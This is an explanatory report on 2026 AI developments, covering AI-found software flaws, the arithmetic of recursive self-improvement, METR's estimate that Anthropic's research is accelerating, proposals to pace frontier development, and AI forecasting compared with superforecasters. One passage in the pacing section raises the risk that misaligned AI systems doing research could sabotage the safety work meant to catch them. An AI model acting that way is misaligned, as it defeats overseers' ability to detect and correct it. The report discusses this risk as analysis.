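Anthropic's project added nearly 12,000 findings of possible software flaws in two months and recorded 15 more fixes. Anthropic reported that 94.2% of the findings it had checked were real, but the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanning tools. VulnCheck concluded that the project was overwhelming the people who have to repair the software.

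*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares these counts with Anthropic's own figures. It accepts part of the criticism but argues that another part misreads the numbers. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find flaws in their own products and fix them quietly, and those fixes never appear in the public record. The 217 is therefore a poor measure of the whole project, but a better guide to open-source software, where a few volunteers often maintain code that thousands of companies use.

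Repair speed matters because it affects how many known flaws remain unfixed. According to queueing theory, that number in a steady state equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time to fix a flaw. Anthropic has recently been finding roughly 1,500 flaws a week. At that rate, if repairs took an average of 12 weeks, about 18,000 flaws would be open at any time. Cutting the repair time to two weeks would reduce that to 3,000. If AI speeds up discovery tenfold but repairs take just as long, the backlog will become ten times as large.

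### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A long list of software flaws is dangerous only if attackers can find the same flaws. In the main public catalogue of such flaws, VulnCheck identified 442 entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It knew of attacks using only two of them. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may have had little interest in them, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

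Schneier argued in 2018 that AI would probably help defenders more than attackers, because defence relied more on slow human work. Defenders also have the source code and can search a program before they release it. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and repairs quickly can fix many of the flaws an attacker would have found. Anthropic gave defenders early access through Glasswing for this reason.

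Attackers have an advantage because they may need only one flaw that defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders remove 95 of them, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the five left. The attacker still has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers go years without an update.

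Large software companies will most likely become safer, while organisations with old or neglected software become less safe, at least for several years. Attackers can now use agents to work through many targets at once, so being small and obscure protects an organisation less than it used to.

Discoveries in mathematics could affect security more broadly, because breaking a cipher makes every program that uses it vulnerable at once. The autumn's results in complexity theory do not break everyday encryption. The 3SUM work weakens some experimental constructions, but ordinary encryption relies on other problems, such as factoring large numbers. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about growth rates and does not provide a practical way to find a key of a fixed length. A practical break would be harder to repair than a software flaw, because an attacker may have copied encrypted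 messages years earlier and no update can protect those copies.

### The feedback argument

AI research is a special case because a good idea can produce a system that generates better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom later described the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Better AI increases the effort and skill, but further progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

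Economists and AI researchers compare the two with a number called *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort so far doubles. Software performance here means how much useful work a fixed amount of hardware can do. If *S* is software performance and *E* is total effort, then

*S* ∝ *E*ʳ

If AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same, each doubling of *S* lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much total effort as the last. With twice the workforce, it therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long, so doublings get faster only if *r* is greater than 1.

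| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Even when *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer unless the company adds hardware.

Estimates of *r* are too rough to show whether it is above 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates based on past software differ by field, with some above 1 for computer vision and below 1 for computer chess. The value of *r* must also eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

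### Limited computing power

The calculation leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. One common model makes research effort proportional to *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*), where *L* is labour, *K* is computing power for experiments and *a* is the weight of labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and doubling labour alone raises effort by only about 41%. If *r* is 1.5 for all research effort, it is then 0.75 for labour alone, and progress slows down.

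In this model, enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of computing power. A stricter model assumes that every new idea requires an experiment of a certain size, so beyond some point a million more AI researchers would just wait for computing power. The partial speed-up formula gives a similar limit.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. Two reasonable versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. Labour could readily substitute for computing power when they counted the total amount, but hardly at all when they allowed for the increasing computing power needed for an experiment at the scale of the largest models. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI researchers could relieve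 the shortage of computing power by becoming better at choosing which experiments to run, but some methods work in small models and fail in large ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

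The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

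Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment from Anthropic, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

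A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in effective research labour, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each had contributed half and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates an increase of about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

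Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about twelve. Such reports deserve caution, since in METR's own 2025 trial experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. As recently as April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

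METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. But a doubling so far does not show that *r* is above 1, because a company that goes from little automation to a lot gets a burst of extra labour whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is low, the burst fades once AI does nearly everything and further gains have to come from better software alone. Anthropic's computing power has also been growing, and the self-sustaining version of the argument does not depend on such growth. The assessment is evidence that AI will soon do most AI research, but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already estimated a more than 60% chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

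### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

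On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The wording matters little for safety, because the policy also counts expected acceleration. The three months of disagreement over 1.97 and 2 matter more, because they suggest that a company can stay below its own threshold for a while by choosing among uncertain estimates, even if it hides nothing from its evaluator.

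### Proposals to pace development

If research speeds up, people get less time to test each model before it helps to build the next one. A flaw in one model's goals could also pass to its successor, and misaligned AI systems doing research could sabotage the work meant to catch it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

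Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

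The wait would weaken the feedback. Suppose the pace of development has doubled, so that a new generation of models takes six months instead of a year. If nobody works on the next generation during the wait, the cycle lengthens to eight or nine months, and the pace is only 1.3 to 1.5 times the old one. In practice staff would carry on with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. But a fixed wait takes up a larger share of each cycle as cycles get shorter. However fast the research became, a company could go through at most four to six such generations a year.

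Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Anthropic could pay for evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new company, but a waiting period would hurt the leader most because it has the strongest model to hold back. A more serious objection is that the best Chinese models are only some months behind, so an American delay of two or three months per generation could use up the American lead unless China agreed to something similar.

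Other critics think the proposal is too weak. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. Anthropic could start its proposed waiting period now, without a law, although competitors would then gain on it.

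Any such law would also have to define a "much stronger" model. METR had unusual access, yet its estimates from the same benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. A regulator would need at least as much access, and the power to use the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena that evidence.

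## Decision quality: forecasting, judgement and choice

Making a decision involves predicting what each option would lead to, judging how good or bad those outcomes would be, and choosing. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if someone takes action *a*, *u*(*o*) is how good that outcome would be, and the sum covers every possible outcome.

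An American judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant would miss the court date if released, and weigh that against the harm of jail. A judge who thinks jail does a quarter as much harm as a missed court date should release anyone whose risk is below 25%. A judge who cares less about the harm of jail might set the limit at 10%. If both judges put a defendant's risk at 20%, the first would release the defendant and the second would not, without either being wrong about the facts.

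Researchers can score the prediction by checking whether a released defendant turns up. They can score the choice only after somebody has decided which values to apply, because no later event can show which judge had the right ones. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* similarly separates a prediction step from a decision step, and notes that courts, banks and employment agencies often need predictions because what they want to know hasn't happened yet. Most evidence on how well AI systems make decisions is therefore about how well they predict.

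### Formulas against experts

Simple formulas often matched or beat experts' predictions long before language models existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with a statistical formula on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formula was clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the expert was clearly better in 6 to 16%. They were about equal in the rest.

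The main advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. Suppose an expert weighs the evidence correctly on average, using an implicit rule that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If mood, fatigue and distraction add random errors, so that the expert's actual judgements correlate only 0.7 with the rule, those judgements will correlate 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with the outcome. Lewis Goldberg found this effect in 1970, when formulas he built to imitate individual clinical psychologists usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists did.

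More complicated formulas aren't necessarily better. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Some outcomes may simply be hard to foresee. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why predictions about people's lives can be so inaccurate despite advances in AI (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of limit as irreducible error.

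### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Comparing a formula with a judge is hard because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem. Judges may also notice things in the courtroom that are missing from the data. The people they jail could then be riskier than the data suggest, which would make an algorithm that would release them seem better than it is.

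Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly solved the problem of comparing an algorithm's bail decisions with judges' decisions. They used data from New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are much stricter than others. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, since their cases' outcomes were known. The algorithm picked the riskiest of these defendants to jail until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge would. The researchers could then compare how many released defendants missed court under the algorithm and under the stricter judge, without guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

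In simulations, using the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% without more missed court dates. The judges made their worst mistakes with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Where judges may also consider public safety or a defendant's children, an algorithm that predicts missed court dates could look better than the judge only because its goal is simpler.

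A randomised trial in Wisconsin was less favourable to algorithms. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing a judge the scores from a simple risk assessment did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following the scores alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg's finding, because the tool was much cruder than Kleinberg's algorithm, and whether an algorithm beats judges depends heavily on which algorithm is used.

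### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of world events mostly avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because an election takes place whatever anyone predicted. Researchers can therefore compare forecasters by their Brier scores, where lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, so the more confident forecast does better. If the event doesn't happen, the 80% forecast scores 0.64 and the 60% forecast scores 0.36.

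A single question reveals very little about a forecaster's skill, since even a good forecaster's 80% predictions should turn out wrong one time in five. Comparing forecasters requires many questions, preferably on unrelated subjects.

### ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that political experts forecast barely better than chance, and later identified superforecasters, who do much better. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the main comparison between superforecasters and AI systems.

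*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, which poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from regularly updated data. One of these "dataset questions" was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half, "market questions", come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them. One was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.

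The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer ones, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier scores for how hard the questions were. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how wrong the market was. In the autumn of 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters got 68% of the way from that score to a perfect one, and GPT-4.5 got 60% of the way. Members of the public fell from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

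Much of GPT-4.5's score on market questions came from copying the current market price, which the prompts included. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

The institute then let outside teams enter systems with any tools they liked. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that by January 2026 the best systems were within 0.017 of the superforecasters' score. xAI gave its model web search, had it make eight forecasts and averaged them, which removes some of the random variation that also weakens human judgement. The company Cassi built a longer process that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If the resulting forecast is far from the market price, a model reconsiders it. This last step improved the score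 by nearly 0.01.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that superforecasters still ranked first overall, but that their lead over Cassi's system could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Their leads over systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also not statistically significant, though p-values of about 0.15 make the case for parity weaker. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and in preliminary results 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions.

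The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up many numbers. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped, and the institute described the results as more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

By the autumn, AI systems and superforecasters were almost exactly level. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems, on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted Brier score. Someone would score 68.9 by giving every event that happened a 68.9% chance and every event that didn't a 31.1% chance. Even the best forecasters, human or AI, are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and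 language models without special tuning averaged just over 61.

### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the July announcement in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is from 2024. The superforecasters in that round also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams that discuss each question and revise their answers. Research by the earlier Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals.

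This is a strong objection, and the institute admits that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Harford reported in October that the institute was still collecting human forecasts, so the comparison with 2024 is the latest available. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same faults if the superforecasters again answer only once and work alone.

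Good Judgment also suspects that the top systems may still be copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this with more than 420,000 market forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and after correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. On the market index, repeating the price in the prompt would have scored 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

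Copying therefore explains a lot about the average entry but can't fully explain the best one. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices and referred to them in some of their written reasoning. Copying does matter when choosing a model. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 on market questions with the market price but only 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. A company that wants a forecast on a question no market covers, such as whether its supplier will go bankrupt, can't assume that a high score on market questions will carry over.

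In a Financial Times test summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market but no better, and its explanations relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters were 100% sure it would happen, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had been below 90%. The superforecasters therefore had a Brier score of 0, while a forecast of 90% scored 0.01. That is a tiny difference on one decision, though Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market at predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions.

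Superforecasters have also been surprised by how fast AI has improved. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, the median AI expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Several of the superforecasters who gave early dates added that beating the baseline wouldn't mean much, because so many systems enter that one will eventually do it by luck.

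### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions in each tournament of its FutureEval series. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the two teams. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

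On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of *b*/*h*, where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. These are the average scores for the bot team:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Significant human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
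| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions were yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3% lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so the test found almost no evidence of a real gap. The small improvement between spring and summer could also be chance.

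The professionals still looked better as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The bots gain a lot when Metaculus combines their forecasts, but only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The averages also understate how often the humans did better. In the spring, they beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots did slightly better than the humans on numerical questions and worse on the other types, though with only 21 numerical questions this may not mean much.

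Specialised systems account for much of the progress. Metaculus runs its own bots, which give a model some news and a fixed prompt. One came first in early 2025, but none made the top ten in spring 2026. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions that is open to everyone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Luck plays a large part in a contest this short, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

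De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks subjective judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often use it as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

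### Whether AI will pull ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction has held so far on accuracy. The two best comparisons with elite forecasters both show a near tie, and the evidence for Alexander's statement that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans is stronger for "equal" than for "beat".

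A tie does not support their explanation, though. AI systems should level off near the human scores if irreducible error has left the best people little room for improvement, but should keep improving if they are only passing the human level. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.016 a year in the best models' adjusted Brier scores. If AI systems drew level with the superforecasters and then improved at that rate for another year, they would score about 0.065 on the 2025 scale, against the superforecasters' 0.081. A lead of that size, or a clearly positive score in the next few Metaculus tournaments, would be hard to reconcile with the prediction.

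Both comparisons also leave out part of what Narayanan and Kapoor specified. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to do best in teams, but Metaculus combines its professionals' forecasts without discussion, and ForecastBench's superforecasters worked mostly alone. Many of the questions are about business, sport or technology rather than geopolitics. Humans might still clearly win a tournament in which teams of superforecasters discussed purely geopolitical questions for weeks.

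### Medical decisions

Medical studies often report larger AI advantages, partly because of the human baseline they use. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a test in which the doctor or AI system has to ask for information and order tests one at a time. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 American and British doctors averaged 20% on a sample of them. But the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist.

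Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the same records of nearly 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department. With only the information available when a patient arrived, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in about two thirds of cases, and the doctors in about half. But the model and the doctors worked only from text, while a doctor in the department can also see how ill the patient looks.

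Neither study affected patients' care, but Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied the use of AI during real visits. Their study covered nearly 40,000 visits to primary care clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, while the others worked as usual. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. The study is good evidence that AI can improve everyday care in busy clinics, but it didn't test whether AI outperforms experts, because the comparison was with ordinary clinicians.

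### Business and investment choices

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether large language models can pick promising businesses, using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The models could not have memorised the results because their training data ended before the projects began.

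The models were compared with 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs. Correlations between the human rankings and the amounts the projects actually raised ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.6, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered about 79% of the pairs of projects correctly, compared with about 60% for the best person.

With only 30 projects, the margin of error for the best model's score runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. That model was also the best of a large group, so its score probably includes some luck. The human comparison is the weakest part, because three investors can't represent a profession. Raising money on Kickstarter also depends on how much a project's page appeals to the public, which a model trained on a vast amount of public writing may be especially good at judging. Judging that appeal is different from predicting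 whether the product will make a profit.

Advice that people have to act on has had less consistent effects. In an earlier trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average, it made no difference to their businesses. Businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly got about 8% worse. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions the owners chose to follow.

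### People and AI together

Putting a person in charge of an AI system can make the results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This loss was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Adding the AI improved results when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

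Statistics offers a simple explanation. Suppose an AI system's typical error is σ_A, a person's is σ_H, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. If the AI system is the more accurate of the two, the best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only if

ρ < σ_A/σ_H

A person whose errors are typically twice as large as the system's can therefore add something only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weighted average gives the person a weight of 14% and reduces the squared error by about 9% compared with using the system alone. An equal average would increase it by 45%. People who overrule a better system whenever they disagree with it give their own estimates far more weight than the best average would.

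The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and many used simple classifiers. Later studies with language models mostly fit the same pattern. In Csaszar and colleagues' study, no combination of people and models beat the best model. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to decide on treatment and next steps in cases with several reasonable options. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual references, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

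Members of the public using language models did much worse than the models alone in a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in 2026. Nearly 1,300 British adults read a description of a medical problem and had to work out what might be wrong and whether to seek help. Given the full description, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking users for missing details.

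Breast cancer screening is the best example of a human-AI combination that works. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, whose final results appeared in 2026, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI found 81% of the cancers, compared with 74% under the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. It raised no more false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The system mostly directed the radiologists' attention. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people more often had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, which they tend to do badly.

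### Conditional forecasts

Most forecasting tests measure how well forecasters estimate the probability of an event, but a decision-maker needs *p*(*o* | *a*), the conditional probability of an outcome given a particular action. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. In November 2026, experts at the institute were working on a new test and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

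Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters tend to throw out a government when the economy is already weak. A forecaster could then be right that the economy is more likely to do badly if the opposition wins, even though the opposition would not have caused it. Someone deciding how to vote needs the causal effect, which nobody can observe directly because only one party wins. One way to separate this effect from the correlation is to have an AI system make forecasts for many combinations of conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast.

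The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with a single change, measure the effect, and compare it with an AI system's prediction. The game is much simpler than the real world, but the tests may at least show how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

De Neufville adds that a single probability, even a correct one, is rarely enough for a decision. People also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Harford similarly says that in human forecasting, experts and decision-makers often learn more from working through a problem together than from the number they end up with.

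### Long-range forecasts

Metaculus's bot tournaments cover events in the next few months, and most of the ForecastBench questions that have counted so far were also short-term. A forecast about 2036 made by today's models can't be scored until 2036, when those models will be long obsolete. The same delay affects research on people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions, which had answers by mid-2025. That is little evidence of which group is right on the rest.

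Forecasts of AI progress have been unusually poor. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. One miss proves little about a forecaster, but repeated underestimates suggest that forecasting from past frequencies works badly when change is accelerating.

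### Choices where values conflict

Some decisions would stay difficult even with perfect forecasts. Suppose everyone agrees that a new road would save commuters ten minutes a day and force 40 families to move. They could still disagree about whether to build it.

Researchers sometimes use people's judgements as the standard instead, but the answers depend on how they ask. *Judging facts, judging norms* compared people who labelled only the facts, such as whether a dog in a photo looked aggressive, with people who judged whether the dog broke a housing rule against aggressive dogs. The factual labels implied more violations than the direct judgements did. A model trained on factual labels would therefore enforce the rule more harshly than people would, even if it predicted every label perfectly. Courts already use predictions of reoffending to make bail and sentencing decisions, which are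 partly moral judgements.

Researchers could still test whether an AI system's choices follow from values that somebody has given it. If a judge states that jail does a quarter as much harm as a missed court date, the system should recommend jail when the chance of a missed date is above 25% and release when it is below. Researchers can count how often its recommendations break that rule. They could apply the same test to the judge, and the evidence on consistency since Meehl suggests that the system would probably do better. People would still have to debate whether a quarter is the right figure.

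## Risks from handing decisions to better decision-makers

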